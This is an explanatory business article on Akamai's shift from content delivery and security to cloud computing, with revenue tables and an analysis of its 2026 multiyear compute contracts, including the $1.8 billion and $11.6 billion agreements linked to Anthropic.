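# Akamai's move from content delivery to AI cloud, and its contracts with Anthropic

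## What did Akamai sell before AI companies became its customers?

Akamai Technologies is an American internet company based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It runs a content delivery network (CDN), a large set of servers in many places that keep copies of web content close to users so that it loads faster. It also sells protection against cyberattacks and rents out computing capacity.

In 2026 the rental business won contracts far larger than anything Akamai had sold before. In May Akamai (2026) announced, along with its first-quarter results, that a "leading frontier model provider" had committed $1.8 billion over seven years. Akamai did not name the customer, but press reports identified it as Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In September Anthropic signed a second seven-year agreement, worth $11.6 billion according to *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*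 (Lincoln, 2026). Akamai (2026) reported total revenue of $4.208 billion for 2025.

Tom Leighton, a professor of applied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his graduate student Daniel Lewin founded Akamai in 1998. Leighton is now its chief executive. According to Akamai's *Annual Report 2025*, its network had more than 4,300 locations at the end of that year, in about 700 cities and over 130 countries. Its customers include Airbnb, eBay, Spotify, The Washington Post and the US Department of Defense. Each accounted for less than a tenth of revenue in each year from 2023 to 2025.

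### How a content delivery network answers a request

Suppose a newspaper keeps its website on a server in Virginia, and a reader in Madrid opens the front page. The Virginia machine is the origin, the place where the original files are. If the newspaper is an Akamai customer, the request goes like this:

1. The reader's browser needs a numeric address for the newspaper's domain name, so it sends a query to the domain name system, the internet's directory. The newspaper has pointed its name at Akamai, and Akamai's own directory servers answer the query.
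2. Akamai's software chooses a server that is near the reader, in working order and not overloaded. It returns the address of that server, which may well be in Madrid.
3. The browser sends its request to the Madrid server. If that server has a current copy of the page, it sends the copy back at once, and the origin does no work at all.
4. If the server has no copy, it fetches the page from the origin, passes it to the reader and keeps a copy for the next person who wants it.
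5. The copy expires after a time that the newspaper sets, perhaps a minute for the front page and a month for the logo. After that the server checks with the origin again.

Pages load faster mostly because the data travels a shorter distance. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to cross the 6,000 kilometres from Madrid to Virginia and return. A browser typically makes about three such round trips before the first part of a page arrives, because it has to open a connection and agree on encryption first. Those trips take about 180 milliseconds, and a server in the same city removes nearly all of that delay. The network also reduces the load on the newspaper's own server. If the network answers 95 of every 100 requests from its copies, the newspaper's server has to handle only the other five.

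A site that keeps copies of its files on ten servers needs a rule for which server stores which file. A simple rule is to divide a number derived from the file's name by the number of servers and use the remainder, but adding an eleventh server then means moving about 91% of the files. Consistent hashing, a method that Leighton, Lewin and colleagues at MIT published in 1997, moves only about 9% of them, and Akamai grew out of that work.

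Some pages, such as those showing a bank balance or a shopping basket, differ for every visitor, so a stored copy wouldn't be useful. For these, the nearby server forwards the request to the origin over connections it keeps open and along routes Akamai has found to be fast. Akamai sells this as web performance. Its other delivery business is media, which means streaming video and large downloads such as games and software updates.

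Website owners, not their visitors, pay for all this. Akamai's delivery contracts generally run for a year or more. They set a minimum usage that the customer must pay for and a rate for anything above it. In an invented example, a publisher might commit to 100 terabytes a month at $10 per terabyte. It would pay $1,400 in a month with 140 terabytes of traffic, and still pay $1,000 in a month with 60.

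### How security became the largest line

When a website uses a CDN, visitors' requests reach the CDN's servers before the website's own, so the CDN is a convenient place to stop attacks. Akamai can absorb a flood of junk traffic meant to take a site offline (a distributed denial-of-service attack) because it has far more capacity than any single customer. It can also filter out requests that carry malicious code and block automated programs that try stolen passwords or copy a shop's prices. Customers who already bought delivery could add these services without rerouting their traffic.

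Akamai later moved into security products that depend less on the delivery network. Its Guardicore software divides a company's internal network into separate segments, so an intruder who gets into one machine cannot easily reach the others. API Security monitors the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Akamai built up that product by buying Neosec in May 2023 and Noname Security in June 2024.

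By 2023, Akamai was already earning more from security than from content delivery. Its published growth rates for 2024 imply that security revenue was about $1.76 billion in 2023, compared with about $1.55 billion for delivery. In 2025, security brought in $2.243 billion and delivery $1.257 billion. Security's growth of roughly $480 million contributed more to the wider gap than delivery's decline of just under $300 million.

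Two newer products, Guardicore and API Security, accounted for more than 40% of the growth in Akamai's security revenue in 2025, though they made up only 13% of that revenue. Together they brought in $293 million, up 43%. Revenue from the rest of the security line grew by only about 6%, to about $1.95 billion.

### Revenue by line through the third quarter of 2026

Until the end of 2025 Akamai divided its revenue into security, delivery and cloud computing. From the first quarter of 2026 it has used three different lines:

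- **Security**, which is unchanged.
- **Delivery and other cloud applications**, which combines the old delivery line with older cloud products such as traffic management, file storage and small add-on programs for websites.
- **Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS)**, which covers rented computing, storage and related services, built largely on Linode, a cloud company that Akamai bought in 2022.

Cloud computing revenue was $708 million in 2025, but only $314 million of that was CIS. The other $394 million or so came from the older applications, which were not growing. In the fourth quarter of 2025, cloud computing as a whole grew 14% and CIS grew 45%. The new grouping makes CIS's growth much easier to see, but it makes delivery harder to compare with earlier years because Akamai's 2026 results no longer give a separate figure for it.

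The table uses the new lines throughout. Percentages compare each period with the same period a year earlier.

| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $2,243m (+10%) | $589.8m (+11%) | $604.4m (+10%) | $622m (+9%) |
| Delivery and other cloud applications | about $1,651m (about −4%) | $389.2m (−7%) | $395.9m (−6%) | $391m (−3%) |
| Cloud Infrastructure Services | $314m (+36%) | $94.6m (+40%) | $99.3m (+39%) | $109m (+34%) |
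| Total | $4,208m (+5%) | $1,073.6m (+6%) | $1,099.7m (+5%) | $1,122m (+6%) |

The figures for the first two quarters come from Akamai's results, the second set from Akamai (2026). The 2025 figure for delivery and other cloud applications is total revenue minus security and CIS revenue. The third-quarter breakdown comes from Lincoln. Its three parts add up to the reported total, and Akamai's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, also lists $109 million for CIS.

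CIS was growing fastest in percentage terms in the third quarter of 2026, but it made up just under a tenth of Akamai's revenue, while security made up 55%. Security also grew more in dollars. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $54 million from a year earlier, while CIS revenue rose by $28 million from the $81 million reported in Akamai (2025). Revenue from delivery and other cloud applications fell by about $14 million over the same period.

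### Why delivery revenue shrinks

Delivery revenue fell 15% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, even though people kept watching video and downloading games. A CDN's revenue is its traffic multiplied by its price, and the price keeps falling because several companies sell much the same service. A customer whose contract is up for renewal can ask each of them for a quote. If Akamai cuts its price by 20% to keep the customer, that customer's traffic has to grow by 25% to make up the lost revenue, and Akamai may face the same pressure at the next renewal.

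The largest customers can also build their own networks. Most of a CDN's costs are fixed, and go to servers, space to put them in, and engineers to run them. A small publisher could never justify that expense, but a company that sends out an enormous amount of video can spread it over so much traffic that running its own network is cheaper than using anyone else's. Netflix, which once paid outside networks including Akamai's to carry its films, now runs its own, called Open Connect. This is awkward for a CDN because the customers with the most traffic are also the most able to leave.

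Akamai's annual report lists both of these pressures and two more. Customers split their traffic among several providers and can shift it to the cheapest. Traffic also depends on what is popular, so Akamai delivers fewer downloads in a year with few popular new games. Akamai also warns that lower traffic has reduced its security revenue in the past.

The decline has slowed. According to *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results* (Wallace, 2026), management said in November 2026 that delivery was stabilizing, but still expected a mid-single-digit percentage fall for the full year. These statements are consistent because revenue from delivery and other cloud applications dropped from $409 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $389 million in the first quarter of 2026, then barely moved for two quarters. If it falls 5% for the year, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $392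 million, roughly the same as in the previous three quarters. Three flat quarters are encouraging for Akamai, but the last drop came at the turn of a year, and it is too early to know whether another will follow.

### Hardware and contract terms

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software, such as databases, web servers and laptop programs. It works quickly through long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. GPUs do most of the work of training and running AI models, which consists largely of that kind of arithmetic, but Akamai's $11.6 billion agreement with Anthropic is for CPU work.

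Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, such as servers, memory and network equipment. Akamai's accounting definitions, *Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, also include the cost of developing software for the company's own use. In the first quarter of 2026, Akamai's capital expenditure was $206 million, with $119 million spent on property and equipment and $87 million on software. A company pays for a server at the start but spreads the cost over the server's working life in its accounts, so a year of heavy building reduces cash well before its full cost is deducted from profits.

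A commitment is the amount a customer has contracted to spend. It becomes revenue only as Akamai delivers the service. The run rate is annualized revenue once the full service is in use.

A hypothetical customer commits to spend $650 million over seven years. Akamai records no revenue on the day the customer signs. In the first year, only half of the machines are running, and Akamai earns $50 million. All of them run for the remaining six years, and Akamai earns $100 million a year, bringing the total to $650 million. The annual run rate is therefore $100 million once all the machines are running, compared with an average of $93 million over the full seven years. If the machines arrive late, revenue moves into a later year, but the commitment stays the same.

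By the time Akamai reported its third-quarter results in November 2026, customers had signed more than $14 billion of multiyear CIS commitments that year, as Lincoln noted, but CIS revenue for the quarter was $109 million.

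## How did Akamai build a cloud business?

Akamai got into cloud hosting by buying Linode, a cloud hosting company that Christopher Aker had founded in 2003. It agreed in February 2022 to pay about $900 million. SiliconANGLE's *Akamai pays $900M to acquire AWS cloud infrastructure rival Linode* (2022) described Linode as an alternative to the big public clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The purchase closed on March 21 (Akamai, 2022).

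Linode rented out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that software separates so that each behaves like its own computer. A developer chooses a size and a city, has the machine running within a few minutes, and can install almost anything on it. Akamai's network could already run short pieces of customers' code, but Linode could also host the database and constantly running programs that an online shop needs.

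Akamai (2022) said it bought Linode so that it could offer one platform on which to "build, run and secure applications". It expected Linode to add about $100 million to its revenue in 2022. It also estimated that the deal's structure would produce tax savings worth about $120 million in present value, reducing the effective price to around $780 million.

Companies also spent far more on computing than on Akamai's older lines of business. In the *AKAM Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Leighton said that many of Akamai's customers are among the world's largest companies and spend at least ten times as much on computing as on delivery and security.

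### Core sites and smaller sites

At the start of 2023, Akamai had 11 cloud computing sites. That February, Akamai (2023) announced plans for two kinds of new site. Core sites would offer everything Linode sold, with three due in the United States and Europe by the middle of the year and ten more to follow around the world. Distributed sites would be smaller and offer only basic computing, in more than 50 cities that the large cloud companies served poorly. In September, Akamai (2023) named seven upcoming core locations: Amsterdam, Jakarta, Los Angeles, Miami, Milan, Osaka and São Paulo.

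A year later the plan for smaller sites grew into a project called Gecko, short for Generalized Edge Compute. The "edge" is the outer part of the network, close to users. Akamai wanted to have virtual machines in 100 cities by the end of 2024. It would then add containers, which package a program with everything it needs so that customers can easily copy it from one site to another. After that, it would add software to choose where each job runs, because few developers want to manage hundreds of sites by hand. The first locations included Bogotá, Johannesburg, Kuala Lumpur, Marseille and Denver (DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, 2024). A games company with players in Bogotá could now run their matches there instead of in Miami or São Paulo.

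By May 2026, some of these services were available in many more locations than others. The locations in this table come from Leighton's remarks on that month's earnings call, and the examples are illustrative.

| What a customer can run | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, which are short programs that start when a request arrives | Choosing which language version of a page to send | All 4,300 locations |
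| Containers that Akamai manages | Converting a live video stream for different screens | Well over 100 cities |
| The full service, with virtual machines, storage and networking | A complete online shop | Several dozen cities |
| Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | An AI model | About two dozen of those cities |

Akamai seems to have missed its original Gecko target of offering virtual machines in 100 cities. Well over a year after the deadline, the full service was available in several dozen cities. Containers were available in more than 100, and some of those cities may offer virtual machines without the rest of the service.

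### Inference Cloud and the Blackwell GPUs

Inference means using a trained AI model to answer questions. Training happens beforehand and can occupy thousands of GPUs in one place for weeks or months. Inference is easier to spread across locations because each request is a separate job.

On October 28, 2025, Akamai launched Inference Cloud with Nvidia (Akamai, 2025). It planned to run inference in many cities, starting with about 20. The service was running in 17 by November 6, according to VectorShift's transcript of that day's earnings call. One early customer, the marketing company Monks, wanted to identify players and plays during sports broadcasts and give coaches tactical advice during the game.

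Akamai chose Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, a GPU from the Blackwell generation. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Akamai's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPU (limited availability)* (2026). A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit in that memory. At one byte each, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, so a model of that size can run on a single card. Larger models have to be split across several GPUs that constantly exchange data, which is easiest when they are all in one building. Akamai's design allows for this by running routine requests near the user and sending harder reasoning to large central data centres.

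In Akamai's *AKAM Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), held in February, Leighton said that test customers had already taken nearly all the GPUs in the first 20 cities. Akamai planned to spend $250 million on roughly ten times as much capacity. On March 3, Akamai (2026) announced that it was buying thousands of Blackwell GPUs. Customers would be able to use them to run models or fine-tune them (train existing models further on their own data).

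In the same announcement, Akamai claimed that its platform could cut inference costs by up to 86% and delays by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with the largest clouds. It did not describe the tests behind those figures, which are best treated as advertising until someone publishes a comparison that names the model, the hardware and the cities.

### When distance matters

Akamai's technical argument for computing in many cities is that it reduces delay and the cost of moving data. The delay matters less the longer the model itself takes to respond.

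Suppose a round trip takes 10 milliseconds to a site near the user and 110 milliseconds to one on another continent. Suppose also that the connection is already open and the model runs equally fast at both sites. The figures below are invented, but realistic enough to show the differences.

| Task | Model's time | Total, near site | Total, far site | Added by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a long answer | 6 s | 6.01 s | 6.11 s | 2% |
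| An agent making 20 requests in sequence, 0.5 s each | 10 s | 10.2 s | 12.2 s | 20% |
| Checking one camera image | 0.02 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s | 333% |

Distance hardly matters for the long answer. If the first words appear after 0.5 seconds at the near site, they appear after 0.6 seconds at the far one, a difference few readers would notice. A far site with GPUs just 5% faster would finish the answer sooner.

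But if the camera checks parts on a conveyor belt moving at one metre a second, a part travels 3 centimetres before the near site responds and 13 centimetres before the far one does. Leighton has said that Inference Cloud is for response times of "a few tens of milliseconds". The far site couldn't achieve that even with a faster chip, because the trip alone takes 110 milliseconds.

An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to get through a task, is a harder case. Akamai argues that the network delay on each call adds up. In the table it does, because the program runs near the user while the model is far away. But a company can move the program to the model's data centre instead of moving the model closer to the user. Then only the user's first request and the final result make the long trip, and the task takes about 10.1 seconds. The delay would still add up if the agent had to keep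 consulting something close to the user, such as a database in the customer's office.

Spreading GPUs out also has a drawback, because more of them sit idle. If two cities on opposite sides of the world each need 100 GPUs in the daytime and 20 at night, separate sites need 200 GPUs in total, while one shared site needs only 120. Akamai can send overflow from a busy city to a quiet one, but those users then lose the benefit of a nearby machine.

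Cloud companies charge customers egress fees for data that leaves their data centres. Akamai already ran a network that carried enormous amounts of traffic cheaply, and in February 2023 it set its egress prices well below those of the large clouds. At hypothetical prices of 8 cents and 1 cent a gigabyte, a video service that sends out 500,000 gigabytes a month would pay $40,000 and $5,000 respectively.

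A 500-word answer is only about 3 kilobytes of text, so a million such answers come to 3 gigabytes, about the same as an hour of high-definition video. Akamai's technical case is therefore strong for video, games and machine control, and weak for a chatbot that writes long answers.

### Shared computing and dedicated capacity

Akamai sells two kinds of cloud products. One is a shared pool of machines, which customers rent by the hour or pay for by the token (a piece of a word that a model reads or writes). The other is dedicated capacity, which Akamai reserves for one customer, often for years. In February 2026, Leighton said Akamai would start selling clusters of hundreds or thousands of GPUs in locations the customer chooses.

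Akamai charges more for machines in the shared pool, but it earns nothing from those that nobody is renting. It charges less for dedicated capacity in return for a long commitment. Ed McGowan, Akamai's chief financial officer, said in May that customers were driving the shift towards reserved machines because capacity was scarce and they wanted to be sure of having some.

Most of Akamai's 4,300 locations don't have enough power for a large cluster. McGowan said delivery and security equipment uses kilowatts, or perhaps a megawatt or two at some of the largest deployments. A typical large computing site has 5 to 10 megawatts and can expand to 20 or 30. Each Blackwell card draws up to 600 watts, so 2,000 of them can draw 1.2 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Akamai rents space for its computing sites from data-centre companies and does not build its own.

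Of the contracts whose terms management had described by May, the largest were for dedicated capacity. McGowan said the $1.8 billion contract covers a set amount of capacity, and no part of the price depends on use. A $200 million contract signed earlier in the year gives another customer a cluster of several thousand Blackwell GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Akamai's stock had its best day in 22 years*. The $11.6 billion agreement that followed in September is for CPUs.

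Dedicated machines can still be spread over many places. McGowan mentioned some customers who want a few thousand GPUs in particular locations, and others who want a lot of CPUs across 20 or 30 locations. On the May call, Patrick Colville, an analyst at Scotiabank, asked whether the $1.8 billion contract was highly distributed or served from fewer than ten data centres. Leighton declined to answer, so it is hard to tell whether the customer was paying for Akamai's wide spread of locations or simply for machines.

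### Does the old network help?

By November 2025, Akamai's largest competitors, the three biggest American cloud companies, were all customers of its Cloud Infrastructure Services. One used Akamai to run the software that selects advertisements, another to coordinate requests between programs, and the third to process media in containers. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC, asked whether this business would last once the cloud companies had enough capacity of their own. Tom Leighton, Akamai's chief executive, replied that they had not run out of capacity and used Akamai because it could run their software closer to users.

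This is fairly convincing. A company with its own cloud has little reason to pay a competitor unless it gets something it lacks, and Akamai is in far more cities. But these customers were running functions and containers, which work on modest hardware in many places, so their choice is much weaker evidence that Akamai has an advantage in supplying thousands of reserved machines.

For the big contracts, management relies more on Akamai's operating experience. The company has run equipment in other people's buildings for more than 25 years, and Leighton thinks it probably deals with more data-centre companies than anyone else. Because it knows how to find space, connect it and keep it working, Akamai could deliver capacity sooner than a newcomer when power and space are scarce. Akamai also competes on price. Leighton said that an AI chatbot company in India saved 45% on computing by choosing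 Akamai over one of the largest clouds, though a single customer picked by the seller is weak evidence.

Sceptics would call a reserved cluster ordinary hosting. The GPUs come from Nvidia, Akamai rents the building, and a rival with enough money can get both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy many more servers, own many of their data centres and design some of their own chips. Akamai also depends on some of the companies it is challenging. Analysys Mason's *Content delivery networks return to the edge* warned that Gecko would put Akamai in direct competition with AWS, one of its biggest partners.

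Anthropic's other purchases support the sceptics. According to The Next Web, it took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and it also uses chips from Google and Amazon. Colossus 1 concentrates its computing in one place, whereas Akamai's network is distributed. Anthropic bought from both at around the same time, so it is probably looking for capacity wherever it can find it. The Next Web drew the same conclusion, but also suggested that Akamai's nearness to users was part of the attraction. That is possible, but neither company had said so, and being near users does little to speed up the long written answers that are a large part of what Claude produces.

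Scarce computing capacity therefore seems to explain the large contracts better than location does, and Akamai's experience seems to have helped it win them. If so, Akamai's position will be weaker once capacity is easy to find, though the contracts protect it for some time. The $200 million agreement runs for four years and was due to start producing revenue in late 2026, so it should come up for renewal around 2030, and the $1.8 billion one in about 2033.

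## How did Akamai's cloud contracts grow to $1.8 billion?

Akamai announced three large CIS contracts between February and August 2026, worth about $2.6 billion in total.

| Disclosed | Customer | Value and term | Average per year | Hardware | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Unnamed US technology company | $200m over 4 years | $50m | Several thousand Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Late 2026 |
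| May 7 | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | $1.8bn over 7 years | $257m | Not given in the announcement | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| August 6 | Unnamed US technology company | More than $600m over 4 years | More than $150m | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |

The May contract is worth nine times as much as the February one in total, but it runs longer, so it is worth only about five times as much per year.

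### The $200 million GPU cluster

Akamai first mentioned this contract on an earnings call and published technical details on March 5 (Akamai, 2026). The GPUs are all in one data centre that has enough power for densely packed machines. The contract also covers other services on Akamai's wider cloud.

Much of the March announcement was about how the GPUs connect. When many GPUs share one job, each does part of the arithmetic, and then they exchange results before any of them can start the next step. Suppose the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and the exchange normally takes 20. If one overloaded link stretches the exchange to 100 milliseconds, every GPU has to wait for it and is idle half the time.

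Akamai's network is meant to prevent this by having enough capacity for every machine to send data at full speed at once. If a queue still fills, the switches make the sender pause so that no data is lost. The storage system spreads files over many flash drives, which the servers can read across the network almost as fast as their own drives.

Small requests that each fit on one GPU would not need a network like this, so the customer probably planned to train or fine-tune models, or to run models too large for one GPU. Adam Karon, Akamai's chief operating officer, also mentioned the performance that the customer's "end-users expect", which suggests that at least some of the GPUs would handle live requests.

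Akamai described the cluster as one of the largest in the world to use this particular card. That is a narrow category, and the cluster's several thousand GPUs are few compared with the 220,000 or more in Colossus 1.

Akamai did not give the exact number of GPUs. If there are 4,000, $50 million a year comes to $12,500 per GPU, or about $1.43 for every hour of the year, including the network, storage and other services. With 3,000, it would be about $1.90 an hour.

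### The $1.8 billion commitment

The May contract would increase annual CIS revenue by 68%. CIS revenue was $94.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about $378 million a year, and the contract would add $257 million a year. The Next Web overstated the increase when it wrote that the contract would more than double that pace.

On the May earnings call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Akamai Technologies Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), McGowan said he expected the contract to bring in $20 million to $25 million in the fourth quarter of 2026. That is at most a little more than a third of the contract's average of about $64 million a quarter over seven years. Either only some of the machines would be running, or they would start partway through the quarter.

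Akamai had to buy the equipment before it could earn most of the contract's revenue. McGowan expected capital expenditure for this customer to be $800 million to $825 million over the following 12 months, or about 45% of the contract's value. Roughly $700 million of that would come in the second half of 2026 and the rest in the first half of 2027. By the end of 2026, Akamai would have spent about $700 million on a contract that had earned it no more than $25 million. Later in May, it raised money by selling convertible notes, a form of debt that can be exchanged for shares.

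At $257 million a year, the customer's payments would cover the cost of the equipment in a little over three years. Akamai also has to pay for space, power and staff from this revenue, so it will take longer to recover its costs.

McGowan forecast that capital expenditure would be 40% to 42% of revenue in 2026. Without the $700 million for this contract, it would have been about 24% to 26%. The forecast excluded any further GPU orders, although McGowan said potential customers already wanted far more GPUs than Akamai had or expected to have.

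Akamai also raised its forecast for CIS growth in 2026 to at least 50%, and predicted that total revenue would grow by at least 10% in 2027, up from 5% in 2025. McGowan attributed the 2027 forecast to the new contract, the $200 million one and other deals that Akamai was still negotiating. Akamai's shares rose 27% in a day after the news.

### How Anthropic's name came out

Akamai described the customer only as a leading American provider of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. That description fits OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

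The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai declined to add anything to its announcement.

Other outlets soon reported the name as fact. The Next Web, for example, named Anthropic in its summary, but its article credited Bloomberg with identifying the customer, so reports like this add no independent evidence.

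Bloomberg's report is still very probably right. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was buying it from several companies. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "80x growth" in annualized revenue and usage in the first quarter of 2026 and said the company was trying to get more capacity as quickly as possible. The "80x" is probably an annualized rate, since a company that triples in three months would grow 81-fold in a year at that pace. Akamai and Anthropic later announced their September agreement publicly, so they were certainly doing business by then.

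If the customer is Anthropic, the contract matters much less to Anthropic than to Akamai. The Next Web put Anthropic's annualized revenue that spring at more than $30 billion. An average year of the contract would cost less than 1% of that, but it would equal about 6% of Akamai's total revenue in 2025.

### The robotics contract

On August 6, Akamai announced that an American technology company had committed to spend more than $600 million over four years. The customer was new to Akamai and wanted computing capacity for developing robots.

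Robot developers often use simulation because real robots are slow and break easily. If a robot arm takes ten seconds to try to pick up a cup, one real arm can make 360 attempts in an hour, while 4,000 simulated arms running at the same speed can make 1.44 million. Developers use the results to improve the software that controls the arm, then test the software on a real arm. These simulations usually run on GPUs, so the contract is probably for GPUs, though Akamai's announcement did not confirm it.

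Simulations also benefit little from running close to users, because nobody is waiting for each answer. If the customer plans to run simulations, this contract is further evidence that the large buyers chose Akamai more for its capacity than for its many locations. The $200 million cluster also suggests this, because it is in a single data centre.

Akamai probably expected little revenue from the robotics contract in 2026. On the day it announced the deal, it kept the low end of its 2026 total revenue forecast at $4.445 billion and lowered the high end from $4.55 billion to $4.53 billion.

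### What the $2.8 billion total includes

Leighton also said in August that "numerous customers" had signed multiyear CIS contracts worth more than $2.8 billion in total since the start of the year. Akamai did not publish a list, but the three contracts it had announced total about $2.6 billion, which leaves roughly $200 million for the rest.

This calculation assumes that the $200 million contract counts towards 2026. The Next Web wrote that Akamai signed it in February, but Akamai disclosed it on a call about the last quarter of 2025. If Akamai signed it before 2026, the contract doesn't belong in the total, and the others are worth about $400 million.

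Leighton had described some smaller customers in May without giving the value of their contracts. A cloud provider in Asia had chosen Akamai's video-processing chips for live streaming. An American company was using Akamai's GPUs for a business voice product, and an Indian one was using them to analyse video for shops. Some of these contracts may be part of the $2.8 billion.

The total may also include money that Akamai would have earned anyway. Leighton specified that the robotics company was a new customer, which suggests that some of the others were not. If a customer that already spends $10 million a year on Akamai's cloud signs a three-year contract for $12 million a year, that could add $36 million to the total but would raise Akamai's annual revenue by only $2 million.

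The yearly averages of the three announced contracts add up to about $457 million. CIS revenue was $314 million in 2025, so these contracts alone could more than double the business once all three are fully running. In September, dpa-AFX's *Akamai, Anthropic Enter $11.6 Bln Multi-year Cloud Agreement* (2026) reported an $11.6 billion agreement, which took the total for the year to about $14.4 billion.

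### Progress by November 2026

Akamai's third-quarter results, published on November 5, included no revenue from the May contract, which was due to start producing revenue in the fourth quarter. Wallace said that problems with suppliers and with other companies' data centres had delayed about $30 million of revenue from the fourth quarter into 2027. Management said that the problems were over and that the contracts were still worth as much.

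It is not clear whether the May contract was one of those affected or had started service on time. In May, Akamai expected no more than $25 million from it in the quarter. Unless Akamai had since raised that estimate, at least $5 million of the shortfall, and possibly all of it, must have come from elsewhere.

GPUs may have been arriving late. In May, McGowan expected capital expenditure to rise sharply in the second quarter, to between $433 million and $453 million, because Nvidia GPUs that Akamai had already ordered were about to arrive. Akamai spent only $347 million. Late GPUs would be more likely to delay the $200 million contract than the May one, because Akamai planned to do most of its spending for the May contract later in the year. The lower spending could also mean that Akamai paid less than it expected, as it had for some components in the first quarter.

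The delay makes Akamai's May forecast for CIS harder to reach. The forecast growth of 50% in 2026 would mean revenue of about $471 million. CIS revenue was $303 million in the first three quarters, so it would have to reach $168 million in the fourth, up from $109 million in the third. If Akamai had been on course for $168 million before the delay, losing $30 million would reduce fourth-quarter revenue to about $138 million and growth for the year to about 40%.

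## What did Anthropic buy for $11.6 billion?

Anthropic bought seven years of dedicated CPU capacity, along with managed support. The companies signed the contract on September 18, 2026, and Akamai announced it on September 24. The price averages about $1.66 billion a year, more than five times Akamai's CIS revenue in 2025.

Akamai set out the terms in a press release, an investor presentation and a Form 8-K, which American public companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It said it would file the full agreement with its report for the quarter ending September 30.

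### The machines and the support

Akamai has to obtain the servers, find space and power for them and keep them running. With managed support, the supplier's engineers usually monitor the machines, replace failed parts and deal with faults, while the customer decides what to run. Akamai said that Anthropic's demand for CPU computing was accelerating (Riley, 2026, *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*).

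Akamai did not announce how many servers it would supply, where they would be or how much power they would use. The price gives only a rough idea of the scale. $1.66 billion a year is about $189,000 an hour. At a hypothetical 2 cents an hour for each processor core, including memory, networking and support, that would rent about 9.5 million cores, or about 4.7 million at 4 cents.

The announcement described the capacity as part of Akamai's "distributed infrastructure", but most of the company's 4,300 locations have too little power for large groups of machines. Some of Akamai's CPU customers wanted capacity in 20 or 30 locations. This contract could plausibly use a similar layout, though Akamai has not said whether Anthropic asked for one.

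Anthropic has made other large purchases in 2026. In July it signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf data centre campus in Kentucky, from which TeraWulf expects about $19 billion, as Riley reported. It also agreed to spend $45 billion on computing from Nscale in West Virginia, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*. The Akamai contract is smaller than either in total, but it costs considerably more per year than the TeraWulf lease, which averages about $950 million. The two prices probably cover different things, because a data centre lease generally pays for the building and its power, while Akamai's price includes the servers.

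### One master agreement, several project plans

A master services agreement dated May 5, 2026 contains the general rules between Anthropic and Akamai. Under that agreement, each project plan sets out one block of capacity and its term. The companies signed two of these plans on September 18, worth $11.6 billion in total.

Under this arrangement, if Anthropic wants more servers, the companies can sign a new plan for them without renegotiating the general rules. Anthropic can also end one plan and keep the others.

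The date of the master agreement helps explain how the September plans relate to the $1.8 billion contract, which Akamai announced on May 7, two days after that date. One of the September plans is called Project Plan 3, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026). Since the companies signed only two plans in September, the numbering suggests that at least one earlier plan exists.

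The $1.8 billion contract is therefore very probably an earlier plan under the same master agreement. The dates and numbering come from the companies' own documents, so they are better evidence that Anthropic was the May customer than the many news stories that repeated Bloomberg Law's report.

The September plans add to the May contract. KSL and Riley reported that the $11.6 billion came on top of the more than $2.8 billion in CIS contracts Akamai had already announced in 2026, which included the May contract.

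| | May contract | September contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | Anthropic, named by Akamai |
| Committed value | $1.8bn | $11.6bn |
| Term | 7 years | 7 years for each of two plans |
| Average per year | $257m | $1.66bn |
| Hardware | Not given in the announcement | CPUs |
| Expected first revenue | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Late 2027 |
| Possible expansion | None announced | Up to $9bn |

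### When the service starts

In its investor presentation, Akamai projected that the first service would begin in late 2027 and that revenue would build through 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*). It projected an eventual run rate of about $1.7 billion a year.

Dividing $11.6 billion by seven gives $1.657 billion, which rounds to $1.7 billion. The match is closer than one might expect, because revenue will be lower while Akamai is still adding machines. If the whole contract had a single seven-year term, and revenue rose steadily from zero to the full rate over the first year, Akamai would earn only half the full rate in that year. It would then need a run rate of about $1.78 billion to collect the $11.6 billion in the equivalent of six and a half full years.

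The likely explanation is that the seven years do not start on the same day for all of the machines. Each plan's term begins when its service starts, so capacity that arrives later also finishes later. In an invented example, the two plans are the same size, and one starts in January 2028 and the other in January 2029:

| Year | First plan | Second plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $0.83bn | None | $0.83bn |
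| 2029 to 2034, each year | $0.83bn | $0.83bn | $1.66bn |
| 2035 | None | $0.83bn | $0.83bn |

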